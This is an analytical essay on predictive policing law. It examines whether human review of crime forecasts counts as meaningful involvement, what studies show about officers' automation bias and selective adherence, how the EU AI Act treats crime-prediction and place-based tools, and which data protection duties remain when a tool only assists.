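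*Suspicion by design* (Dixon, 2025) argues that recent police practices have begun to erode the PACE standard, and connects this with tools such as risk scores and live facial recognition. It is an opinion piece on the website of StopWatch, a British group that campaigns on stop and search, and does not measure how often officers rely on a forecast. Such reliance would be hard to prove in a particular case. Officers must explain their grounds before a search, but an officer who was influenced by a map may honestly describe only the rucksack.

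The link between place and search is closer under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. An inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can authorise officers to search people there for weapons without suspecting them individually. Unlike a patrol plan, the authorisation changes the legal position of everyone in the area. If an inspector granted it just because software had ranked the area highly, residents would have a much stronger argument that it adversely affected them. They would still have to show that the authorisation was a decision about each of them and that the inspector had not really considered it.

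### Patrols as ordinary management

Police forces can reply to most of these arguments that they have always had to choose which streets to patrol, and that choosing well is ordinary management. The Metropolitan Police says its modelling helps it use resources efficiently, and that the results can also support work with other organisations or changes to the design of a place. The same map that leads to a patrol may also lead to better street lighting, which few people would call a decision about the residents.

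Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias. Residents of high-crime areas are often victims of crime, and a rule that made patrols there legally difficult could leave them with less protection.

The safeguards also support the police view. They require that people be told about a decision and be able to contest it, which makes sense for someone refused a place on a rehabilitation programme. But when a patrol lasts 15 minutes, it is unclear whom the force would inform, or what a successful challenge would change once the officers had left.

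These are good reasons to think that legislators had individual cases in mind. But they don't show that patrols are harmless, and Jabri's results suggest that the same patrols can both reduce crime and widen racial disparities. The management argument is convincing when the software ranks streets by their recorded crimes, but much less so when a street ranks highly because of who lives there.

### Two versions of the inspector's list

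Suppose first that the English force's software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The inspector approves the top 20 squares without reading them, and an officer in one of them searches a man. The burglary records are probably personal data about the victims, so the first condition is arguably met. But the list is not a decision about the man, because the software evaluated nothing about him and would have produced the same list if he had stayed at home. Before the search, the list affected him by putting a patrol car nearby. The search affected him far more, but the officer made that decision. He would have no claim to the safeguards, even though no human really considered the list.

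In the second version, the software also uses the addresses of known offenders. Real tools could work this way. In 2015, Palantir obtained a US patent for a crime map that can raise an area's estimated risk when an offender leaves custody. When asked whether its modelling used offenders' addresses, the Metropolitan Police said it "primarily" used data about the landscape, which does not quite rule out addresses.

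Suppose the software adds 0.01 to a square's daily rate for each resident with a recent burglary conviction. A woman with such a conviction lives in a square whose rate would otherwise be 0.01. Her record doubles the rate to 0.02 and moves the square into the top 20. Her address and conviction are personal data. The list also begins to look like a decision about her, because the software has in effect estimated her risk of offending, and the patrol would go elsewhere if she moved. Lynskey regards any forecast that uses personal data as profiling, which is doubtful for a list based on crime locations but fits this one well. If 15 people with convictions lived in the square, the woman's own record would matter less, and her argument that the list is a decision about her would be weaker.

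The adverse effect would depend on what officers did. A car that passes her building once a shift probably affects her too little to count. If officers learn from the briefing why the square is on the list and watch her door, she is under the kind of increased surveillance the Working Party described.

If the man is only passing through, his position is the same as before, because the software used the woman's record and not his. But the woman may now meet the first three conditions. If she does, whether she gets the safeguards depends on whether the inspector properly considered the list.

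## Do police staff exercise judgement over the forecasts?

Police staff often exercise judgement over the forecasts, but they don't always improve them. Some follow the tool, some ignore it, and some trust it more when it agrees with what they already think. Researchers have mostly studied officers on patrol and know much less about the inspectors and commanders who approve patrol plans. An officer who ignores the map reduces the forecast's influence on people in the marked squares, but doesn't make the inspector's approval of the map any more thoughtful.

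### Automation bias and selective adherence

The usual worry about human review is automation bias. One form is the error of commission, in which someone follows a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that it is wrong. An inspector would make this error by following a forecast and sending a patrol to guard a row of shops, despite knowing that they had burned down the week before.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), note that the evidence for automation bias comes mainly from fields such as aviation and health care, where people have long worked with highly reliable systems. Police officers are unlikely to develop the same trust in crime forecasts, because so few come true. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than one in 200 did.

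Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it matches what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Selten and colleagues build on, tested for automation bias and selective adherence by showing people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

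### An experiment with Dutch officers

Selten and colleagues ran a similar test with police. In May 2021 they sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, for a total of 294 responses. The scenarios were a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose one of two places to wait for fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers modelled the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing.

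In interviews before the experiment, officers said that cash machine robbers almost always escape by fast car on a main road. A recommendation to wait near the highway therefore matched professional judgement, while one to wait at the other place went against it. The researchers chose at random which recommendation each officer saw and whether it came with a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows.

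| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the matching recommendations more, by almost 0.4 points, a statistically significant difference. The explanations had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that officers trust and follow AI when it confirms what they already think.

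This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results. Officers' average trust in the contrary recommendations was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so officers did not dismiss these recommendations. The researchers tested whether officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, but not whether they followed the matching ones more often. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 27%. At that rate, a 0.4-point gap in trust would raise the odds by only about 10%.

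The task also differed from planning a patrol, where an inspector considers 20 squares and there is no emergency. Each officer in the experiment had to choose between two options while a suspect was on the run. Most importantly, the officers had not used the mock system before. An inspector who approves a list every day for a year might come to trust it more, or stop reading it. Selten and colleagues recommend studying repeated use for this reason.

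The result for explanations matters because regulators expect a reviewer to understand how a system works. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, two of the researchers and a colleague propose that an explanation should help someone decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its success depends on the person, the task and the organisation (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025). An inspector who knows why a square ranks high still needs a reason to question the ranking and enough time to do it.

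### What British officers said they would do

For *The ‘uberization of policing’* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four large UK police forces in 2017 and 2019, including frontline officers, analysts and designers of predictive tools. They found a wide gap between those who planned the tools and those who had used them.

A chief inspector who was helping to develop new software imagined an app that would send officers to a hotspot and give them a task there, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. The chief inspector compared this to how Uber directs its drivers. The chief inspector and a software developer expected officers to resist, so they suggested awarding points for each visit and publishing the scores. The chief inspector complained that officers like to drive on the main roads towards the city centre and so miss hotspots in the side streets.

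That may be a fair complaint about patrols, but a points system would weaken the defence that forecasts merely assist officers. Officers who lose points for going elsewhere are less free to disagree with the forecast, even if the force's policy leaves the choice to them.

Many officers who had used the tools were sceptical. Some said they already knew what the software predicted, such as that shoplifting would happen in shopping centres. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence said it pointed to the people and places she already expected. Others worried about the data. One officer said a forecast built on stop and search records would disproportionately pick out young Black men, because officers had disproportionately searched them. Another warned that "hotspots get hotter" when police visit them, because each patrol finds more crime to record.

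The most sceptical officers said they would switch the tools off, or switch them on but rarely follow them. The head of a digital policing unit could not imagine officers getting an answer from a machine and choosing to "just blindly go and do that".

These interviews are good evidence that officers notice the weaknesses of a forecast, but weaker evidence of how they behave. Police contacts helped to recruit the participants, many of whom worked with data or technology rather than on patrol. The officers were also often describing what they intended to do, and someone who intends to put judgement first may still follow the map at the end of a long night shift.

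Sandhu and Fussey claim in a note that responding automatically to an algorithm's prompts would breach UK data protection law. This claim was too broad even in 2020, because the law restricted only significant decisions about individuals.

### Riding along in Philadelphia

Researchers in Philadelphia watched officers work with forecasts. The city's police tested a program called HunchLab in a randomised trial from June 2015 to January 2016. For each eight-hour shift, the software picked three squares per district, each measuring 500 by 500 feet. The trial covered 20 districts and assigned them at random, five to each of four conditions:

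- officers patrolled as usual;
- officers heard about the squares at roll call and went there when they could;
- a marked car also patrolled the squares;
- an unmarked car patrolled them instead of a marked one.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher's *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* draws on 101 sets of notes from researchers who rode in the assigned cars. Many officers resented the squares. One group grew angrier with each emergency call they thought the trial prevented them from answering. An officer with ten jobs waiting told a researcher sarcastically, "So I'm really gonna patrol that grid area".

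Some of their criticisms showed the local knowledge that a reviewer ought to bring. Two officers said that the software had not moved a square after a homicide a block outside it. They seem to have expected more shootings nearby, and retaliation does sometimes follow a shooting within a few streets. An inspector who shared that concern would have had a good reason to add a square.

Other criticisms were less sound. The same officers complained that the software had chosen nearly the same squares three nights in a row although no violent crime had happened there. But three nights without violent crime are normal in such a small area, and the patrols may have prevented it. Participants in Amnesty International's *PHRP Expert Meeting on Predictive Policing* (2019) pointed out that when patrols deter crime, no one can tell whether the forecast was right. An inspector who sends a patrol somewhere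 quiet may therefore never learn whether it was needed, which makes it hard to learn from experience.

Staff also judged forecasts more harshly than other maps made from the same data. A supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's own crime maps "to see where crime really happens", even though HunchLab used the same crime records. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted the district's maps because they showed what officers already knew, but saw forecasts as a challenge to their expertise. They cite Sarah Brayne's fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, in which a captain similarly described officers insisting that they already knew where the crime was.

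Although others objected, one officer with several years in her district was pleased that the forecast squares took her down streets she had never patrolled. She learned from the software while still using her own judgement, which is what forces say they want from these tools.

The trial is a limited test of whether officers follow forecasts, because the department ordered the assigned cars to follow them. Its effects on crime were modest. Ratcliffe (2020) found that property crime fell where marked cars patrolled the squares, but the squares were so small that effects were hard to detect. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects". Officers who only heard about the squares at roll call produced no clear reduction, possibly because they were too busy to visit the squares often.

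### The same tool in different forces

How freely staff can depart from a forecast depends partly on the organisation they work for. Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared similar predictive policing systems in Germany and the Netherlands. According to Selten and colleagues' summary, Dutch police treated the system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from its recommendations. Meijer and his colleagues attributed the difference to administrative culture and existing ways of working.

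Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, found that Berlin's KrimPro system shaped professional assessments and centralised control over police work, so its effects went beyond individual patrols. Two forces could therefore buy identical software, and only one of them might have meaningful human involvement. A supplier's description of its product as "decision support" doesn't show whether either force has it.

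Other staff may exercise judgement before an inspector sees the list. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that people who work with data in the Dutch police also have discretion. Much of their work happens long before any particular decision, so it would not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft guidance. But an analyst might go through each morning's list, check the crimes behind every square and remove any squares that make no sense. If the analyst has the authority to make those changes, the force could rely on this review as meaningful involvement even if the inspector approved the result without reading it.

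### The 41 per cent figure from Los Angeles

*A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) explains that some patrol software can record how long officers spend in each area and compare their movements with its forecasts. A police force could use such records to show that its officers often patrol outside the forecast areas. In the best-known figure of this kind, Los Angeles officers spent 41% more time in the areas that PredPol selected, which seems to suggest the opposite.

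*Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) attributes the figure to an audit by the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission. The increase was from 2017 to 2018, and vehicle-related crime fell by only 3%. But the auditors found that officers made very few visits to most of the areas, and that the visits were short. When the starting point is low, a small change can be a large percentage increase. For example, an average visit that grew from five minutes to seven would be 40% longer.

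The measurements were not reliable either. The department's two dashboards for time spent in forecast areas often showed very different figures. Officers entered some of the time by hand, while an automatic system relied on the location of their cars. That system could have recorded a patrol when an officer had parked in a forecast area to write a report.

Even accurate figures would not show why officers were there. They might have been following the forecast or answering calls in a busy area they would have visited anyway. The earlier Los Angeles trial is better evidence that maps influenced patrols, because crime fell more on days when officers had the software's map than on days when they had the analyst's. But the officers didn't know which map they had, so the trial doesn't show whether they exercised judgement over the software.

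### Is selective adherence meaningful involvement?

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* distinguishes between officials who ignore an algorithm, those who defer to it and those who combine it with their own judgement. The first two cases are legally fairly simple, because an inspector who ignores the software has clearly made the decision and one who approves everything without reading it has not.

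Selective adherence is harder to classify because it looks like judgement from the outside. Suppose an inspector approves a square on a large housing estate in two seconds, thinking "there's always trouble there". The inspector then removes a square in a quiet cul-de-sac because "nothing ever happens there", without noticing that burglars broke into three of its houses last week.

The removal is the inspector's own decision. It is a bad one, made without considering the relevant data as regulators expect, but it would be odd to call it solely automated when the software recommended the opposite. It is less clear that the approval is the inspector's own decision, because the inspector had the power to remove the estate square but never asked why it was on the list that day. This resembles the ICO's recruitment case, in which the manager glanced at the low-scoring candidates before rejecting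 them. A single review can therefore include both decisions that a person made and decisions that a person only appeared to make.

A police force could reply that the inspector's view of the estate comes from years of experience, which a human reviewer is supposed to contribute. The reply is good if the inspector uses that experience to assess the particular square. An inspector who knows that the estate's burglaries usually happen on weekday afternoons has a reason to keep the square on a Tuesday and drop it on a Sunday. But a general sense that the estate is rough would lead to the same decision every day, whatever the software forecast.

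It also matters whether the inspector decided to patrol the estate before or after seeing the list, which the approved version does not show. If the decision came first, a human had considered the matter and the software's recommendation merely matched the conclusion. An opinion formed only on seeing the square may be no more than a justification for accepting the recommendation.

Selective adherence is more troubling with scores about people. A tool might class two suspects as high risk, leaving a custody sergeant to decide whether to offer each a place on a rehabilitation programme. The sergeant might overrule the score for the first, who seems like a decent lad who made a mistake, and accept it for the second, who fits the sergeant's idea of a criminal. The force could cite the 50% override rate as evidence of independent judgement, even though the sergeant's prejudice may have decided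 both cases.

A court could well find that the sergeant was meaningfully involved, because the legal test is whether a human really took part in the decision, not whether that human was fair. The second suspect might have a discrimination claim but would lose the safeguards for automated decisions. Selten and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that officers may correct a faulty recommendation that strikes them as wrong, but are unlikely to correct one that matches their own bias. Officers may also resist a fair system when it contradicts that bias.

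### Testing whether review is real

The quality of review can't be judged from a high approval rate alone. Suppose two hypothetical inspectors each receive 20 squares a shift for five shifts, and each approves 98 of the 100 and removes two. The force also knows which squares each inspector would have chosen without the software. In this simplified example, both inspectors removed only squares they would not have chosen themselves.

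| | Inspector A | Inspector B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's squares that the inspector would have chosen unaided | 70 | 97 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 3 |
| Software's squares that the inspector approved | 98 | 98 |
| Disagreements in which the software prevailed | 28 (93%) | 1 (33%) |

Inspector A would have chosen differently for 30 squares but accepted the software's choice for 28 of them. Inspector B rarely disagreed with the software. Both have an approval rate of 98%, so the rate does not distinguish between them. A lower rate would not be much more informative, because an inspector could remove three squares from every list at random to look diligent.

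To make this comparison, a force needs **blind prior judgements**. On randomly chosen shifts, the inspector would pick 20 squares before seeing the software's list. The Kent analyst needed two or three minutes a square, so this would take up to an hour, and a force might do it on one shift in ten. Selten and colleagues had a similar comparison group, in which officers chose a location with no recommendation, but left it out of their analysis because they could not use it to test their hypotheses.

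Some of Inspector A's 30 disagreements might be chance, because an inspector asked to pick 20 squares from about 18,000 would probably not pick the same 20 twice. The force could measure this by asking the inspector to repeat the exercise with the same information a few weeks later. It could also count a neighbouring square as a match, since a patrol would usually cover both. Writing down a choice may make the inspector more determined to defend it, in which case the test would underestimate how often the inspector gives way to the forecast on an ordinary morning. Asking a second inspector to make the blind choices would avoid that problem, but the results would then also reflect differences between the two inspectors.

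Even if the 93% figure were reliable, it would not prove that Inspector A approved the forecasts without exercising judgement. The software might have included burglaries that the inspector had not heard about, and it is sensible to change one's mind after reading the records. The force needs to distinguish an inspector who was persuaded by evidence from one who deferred to the software.

Deliberately planted errors can help with this, because a careful reader of the evidence should not accept a mistake. They are a more demanding test than the random squares that the Dutch data protection authority suggested, since a random square might happen to be a reasonable place to patrol. The inspector should be able to discover each planted error. For example, a square might rank high only because someone recorded three burglaries on the wrong street, while the crime reports show the correct address.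 A colleague would have to remove any errors the inspector missed before officers received the list.

The force could also use planted errors to look for selective adherence. Over several months, it might plant 20 errors in places the inspector regards as trouble spots and 20 in places the inspector regards as quiet. Suppose the inspector removes 18 of the errors in quiet places but only 3 of those in trouble spots. The inspector has caught 21 of the 40 errors, but is hardly checking the forecasts for trouble spots.

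The 18 successes may not show that the inspector can find errors. If the inspector also removes nine out of ten correct squares in quiet places, they are rejecting every square that seems unlikely. The force should therefore compare how often the inspector removes false squares with how often they remove correct ones of the same kind. A much higher removal rate for false squares would be good evidence of real review.

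These methods measure a reviewer's habits, but a legal dispute usually concerns one decision. A custody sergeant who caught every planted error in March could still have accepted a particular suspect's score without scrutiny in April. So good test results can't replace the case-by-case evidence that the Amsterdam appeal court wanted from Uber.

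## How does the EU AI Act treat crime prediction?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them or from their personality traits. Careful human review does not exempt such software, because the ban depends on what the prediction is based on. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, and the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems probably don't either. The Act does not govern policing in Britain, but the inspector's patrol plan would raise the same questions in an EU member state.

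### A different use of "solely"

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans the sale or use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. "Solely" here describes the basis of the prediction, whereas in data protection law it describes a decision in which no human plays a meaningful part.

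Suppose software scores a town's residents for their risk of committing burglary, using only their age, address, debts and car. A detective with the authority to reject the scores spends an hour reviewing each of the highest ones and decides whom to watch. The detective may well be meaningfully involved in those decisions, in which case they would not count as solely automated under data protection law. But the force has used software that the AI Act bans, because the scores are based only on personal characteristics.

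The article exempts AI that supports a human's assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" means that the facts must come before the software is used. If the software picks out a resident and the detective then finds stolen goods in his garage, the discovery doesn't make the earlier score lawful. Software could have helped to assess the suspicion if the detective had found the goods first.

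*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes exempt software as a supportive tool rather than the primary decision-maker. Police forces describe nearly all their tools that way, so the description can't settle whether the exemption applies. The force must also have objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

### The Commission's guidelines

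The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) followed two days later. They are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the guidelines, the ban applies only if three conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
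2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The third condition is that a system's scores rest solely on profiles. The Commission requires any other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and suggests that established, verifiable facts are the most likely to qualify. Without this requirement, a police force could avoid the condition by adding weather data to its burglary scores. A neighbourhood's crime rate would not count as another element, because the Commission treats living in a high-crime area as part of a person's profile.

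One of the Commission's examples is a police tool that scores children and adolescents for their risk of future violent and property offending. It uses their relationships, so a child can score high because a brother, friend or parent does. Police then register and monitor the children and refer them to youth care services. The Commission thinks the ban is likely to cover such a tool. A brother's burglary may be a verifiable fact, but it is not linked to criminal activity by the child.

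The Commission is more generous to the authorities in other examples. A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial may use a risk tool trained on criminal histories in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. The ban targets much the same characteristics. The Commission allows the tool because the judge has to find valid grounds for detention and the software only assists. This reasoning is convincing if the judge bases the decision on those grounds, but if the judge simply adopts the score, the accused may stay in custody partly for being young and unemployed.

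The Commission also allows software that flags threatening behaviour in a crowd, provided that a human meaningfully assesses the flag before anyone acts on it. Human review alone would not be enough here, because the flag must also be based on what the person is doing. For the standard of review, the Commission refers to the CJEU's ruling on airline passenger data.

### When a place forecast becomes a prediction about a person

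The guidelines exclude place-based prediction because, "in principle", it does not assess a specific individual. In the Commission's main example, which resembles PredPol, software scores areas of a city for the likelihood of crimes such as burglary, using past crime rates and supporting information such as street maps. Police use the scores to decide where to send more or fewer patrols.

The exclusion no longer applies when a system uses a location's risk score as part of a person's profile. Suppose officers use an app that combines the risk rank of the map square where a man lives with his age and employment status to estimate his risk of committing burglary. The Commission would call this app person-based, even though one of its inputs is a place forecast. The ban would apply unless the assessment was also based on something substantial, such as evidence linking him to a burglary.

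The inspector's list is an easy case if the software uses only reports of past crimes. It is harder if residents' burglary convictions also raise a square's rate. The guidelines discuss using a place's score to profile a person, but not using personal records to score a place. A woman whose conviction moved her square into the top 20 could argue that the software had estimated her risk of offending and merely added it to the square's total. The force would reply that it lists only squares, and that her conviction is a verifiable fact about a crime.

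Her argument fits the ban's purpose, which is to make police judge people on what they have done and not on predicted behaviour. But her conviction makes the case uncertain, because her score would not rest only on characteristics such as her age or address. Even if the ban did not apply, the software would be hard to defend as purely place-based.

### The comparison with social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring and does not contain the word "solely". It covers AI that evaluates people or groups over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated social context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.

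The Commission says that the ban can apply even when an official combines a trustworthiness score with a human assessment of additional facts, provided that the score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly in SCHUFA, which the Commission cites on a related point.

Adding substantial facts about a crime can therefore take a prediction outside Article 5(1)(d), but an official who adds facts can still break Article 5(1)(c) if the score largely determines the outcome. Some tools could break both bans. The Commission's example is a tax authority that profiles every taxpayer on traits such as dual nationality and number of children to find possible criminal tax offences.

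The social scoring ban has a fairly wide exception for police. The Commission says the ban does not cover police scoring that uses data relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime, if the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate under criminal and police law. Still, the ban protects groups as well as individuals, so residents might try to use it against a forecast that ranked housing estates by their tenants' nationality or debts. They would have to persuade a court that the software had classified them as well as their estates.

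### Which police tools are high-risk?

The Act permits high-risk systems but imposes duties such as human oversight. Annex III lists five police uses as high-risk: assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. A provider can claim an exemption for software with a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as checking that a probation officer has filled in every field of a form. The human's role may help to show that the task is limited, but adding an approval button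 is not enough, and software that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

Taken together, the two sets of guidelines would classify police tools as follows.

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Terrorism score based only on age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Banned |
| Score for children based on the risk levels of relatives and friends | Probably banned |
| Reoffending score for a young suspect in detention | High-risk |
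| Risk score for a possible victim of domestic violence | High-risk |
| Search for suspects among registered sex offenders after a child goes missing | High-risk |
| Burglary forecast for a neighbourhood, not linked to individuals | Neither |
| Software that links similar crimes into a series | Neither |

On this approach, Durham's HART tool would have been high-risk if a force in the EU had used it, because it scored people already in custody. The Commission regards the facts behind a detention or conviction as enough to take a reoffending score outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a score for someone with a ten-year-old conviction whom police do not suspect of anything new. The conviction is verifiable, but it proves only the old crime. The Act's preamble refers to a reasonable suspicion, which is a good argument for applying the ban to a score based only on an old record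 and personal characteristics.

A patrol forecast that only maps locations is probably not high-risk. Under the draft, the uses concerning victims, offenders and profiling do not cover mapping locations, and predictive crime mapping falls outside Annex III as long as the software does not profile individuals. The draft also excludes software that schedules patrol shifts, which it groups with accounting and equipment management. That example concerns staff rosters, so it gives little support to a force that uses software to choose which streets to patrol.

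Under the draft, place-based forecasts are neither banned nor high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, which states that a system that escapes the ban will be high-risk, is therefore wrong about them. By contrast, Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that automated police data analysis tools, which search and connect police databases, are regularly high-risk.

The draft's wording could still leave doubt about whether a near-repeat forecast is exempt. In one passage, the Commission describes an exempt system as relying "solely on geographical and non-personal data", or on the density of people in an area. Burglary records are probably personal data when the police hold them, so a strict reader could say that the forecast doesn't qualify. The better reading is that it does, because in the draft's specific examples the exemption depends only on whether the software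 profiles people or links its prediction to them.

The other difficulty is that predicting repeat burglaries comes close to assessing a household's risk of becoming a victim. The draft excludes from the high-risk category forecasts that cover people only because they are in a risky area. That exclusion applies to a forecast for a square with a hundred flats. A tool that ranked individual homes and used each household's history as a victim would be much closer to the high-risk category.

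### Should patrol forecasts be exempt?

The main argument for the exclusion is that the ban protects people from being judged on predicted behaviour, and drawing up a patrol plan doesn't involve judging any individual. The Commission gives the example of a terrorism threat level for a government district, which applies to everyone there and does not single anyone out as a suspect. It also accepts that crime prediction can help police forces with scarce resources work more efficiently. The field trial in Los Angeles gives some support to the claim about efficiency.

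Critics can cite the Commission's warning that historical crime data may perpetuate or reinforce bias, which applies to maps of predicted crime as well as to individual risk scores. A forecast that names no one can still affect some residents more than others. Amnesty International UK objects to both geographic tools and those aimed at individuals, and Jabri's findings on racial disparities in arrests support the concern.

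These objections are not strong enough to justify banning place forecasts, since Jabri also found that serious crime was lower in the listed squares, and a human analyst would use much the same records. They better support classifying the forecasts as high-risk, which would let forces keep using them under additional duties. Extra patrols can lead to surveillance and arrest, two risks the Commission cites, along with the imbalance of power between police and public, to justify the police category.

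The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so neither the guidelines nor a court can add patrol forecasts to it. The Commission can amend the list through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the conditions in Article 7 are met.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

The Act requires human involvement when a tool is high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the European Commission, these people must understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias, and intervene or stop using the tool if it does not work as intended.

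The requirements resemble the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, but they serve a different purpose. If a custody sergeant properly considers every reoffending score, the decisions may fall outside the rules on automated decision-making. But the tool remains in the high-risk category, and the sergeant's review is part of what the force must do because of that.

Oversight of individual cases also has limits. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases (about 11,000 a year, if that rate held throughout), relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. A probation officer could have overruled a score that looked wrong, but could hardly have discovered from one offender's file that the model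 was out of date. The justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines had cited OxRec as an example when describing the opportunities that such systems offer.

### Dates and enforcement

Police forces do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The regulation came from the same package as the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, which has not become law. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's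 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

The classification guidelines are not final either. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission could still change what the draft says about crime mapping.

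The delay does not affect the ban on crime prediction, which has applied since February 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that August. The 2026 regulation added bans to Article 5, but these concern AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

Enforcement of Article 5 has only just begun. Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in fields including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). No regulator appears to have announced action against a police force under Article 5(1)(d). The Act may also not cover some tools, because it exempts AI used exclusively for national security. A system intended for both national security and law enforcement must comply, but the Future of Privacy Forum criticises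 the Commission for not explaining where one ends and the other begins.

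## Which duties remain when a tool only assists?

When a tool only assists, a police force must still follow general data protection law if the tool uses personal data. Equality law and human rights law bind the force even if the tool uses no personal data, and a court can review what the force did. An officer's careful check does not satisfy these duties. Few of them require the force to tell anyone that it used software.

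### Data protection beyond automated decisions

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets six principles for how police handle personal data in law enforcement. A force must process the data lawfully and fairly, collect them for specified purposes and use no more than it needs. It must also keep them accurate and secure, and delete them once it no longer needs them.

These principles apply no matter how carefully a custody sergeant considers a risk score. If a suspect's file wrongly includes his brother's burglaries, the suspect can require the force to correct it. If a tool like Durham's HART uses his postcode, the force should be able to explain why it needs a postcode to predict whether he will reoffend.

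A police force must meet a stricter test to use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Unless the person consents, the force may use such data only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. It must also meet one of the conditions listed in the Act and have a policy document explaining how it complies. If adding mental health records to a reoffending tool raised its accuracy from 62% to 63%, the force would struggle to show that it strictly needed those records, even if an officer made every decision.

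A force must write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the assessment, the force must identify the risks and explain how it will deal with them. It would almost certainly need to write one for software that scores suspects.

People also have rights to information, but they can learn little about the software this way. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a force can meet its basic duty by publishing general information, such as why it processes personal data and how to complain. Anyone can ask for a copy of their own data, which would normally include a risk score. But the Act's list of what the force must supply does not include how the software works or what part a score played in a decision. The force can also withhold data to avoid prejudicing an investigation, and need not say it has done so if that would defeat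 the purpose of withholding it.

The ICO can demand information from a force, inspect it, order it to change its practices and fine it up to £17.5 million. The person affected can complain to the ICO or go to court.

These duties and remedies do not apply if the force processes no personal data, but leaving names off a map does not guarantee that. An analyst might turn a year of burglary reports into a count for each map square and give the software only the counts. Processing the counts could then fall outside Part 3, but processing the reports would not, because they concern identifiable victims.

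### The Gangs Matrix

The ICO's best-known action against a police database relied on general principles like these. The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. It rated each person red, amber or green based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*.

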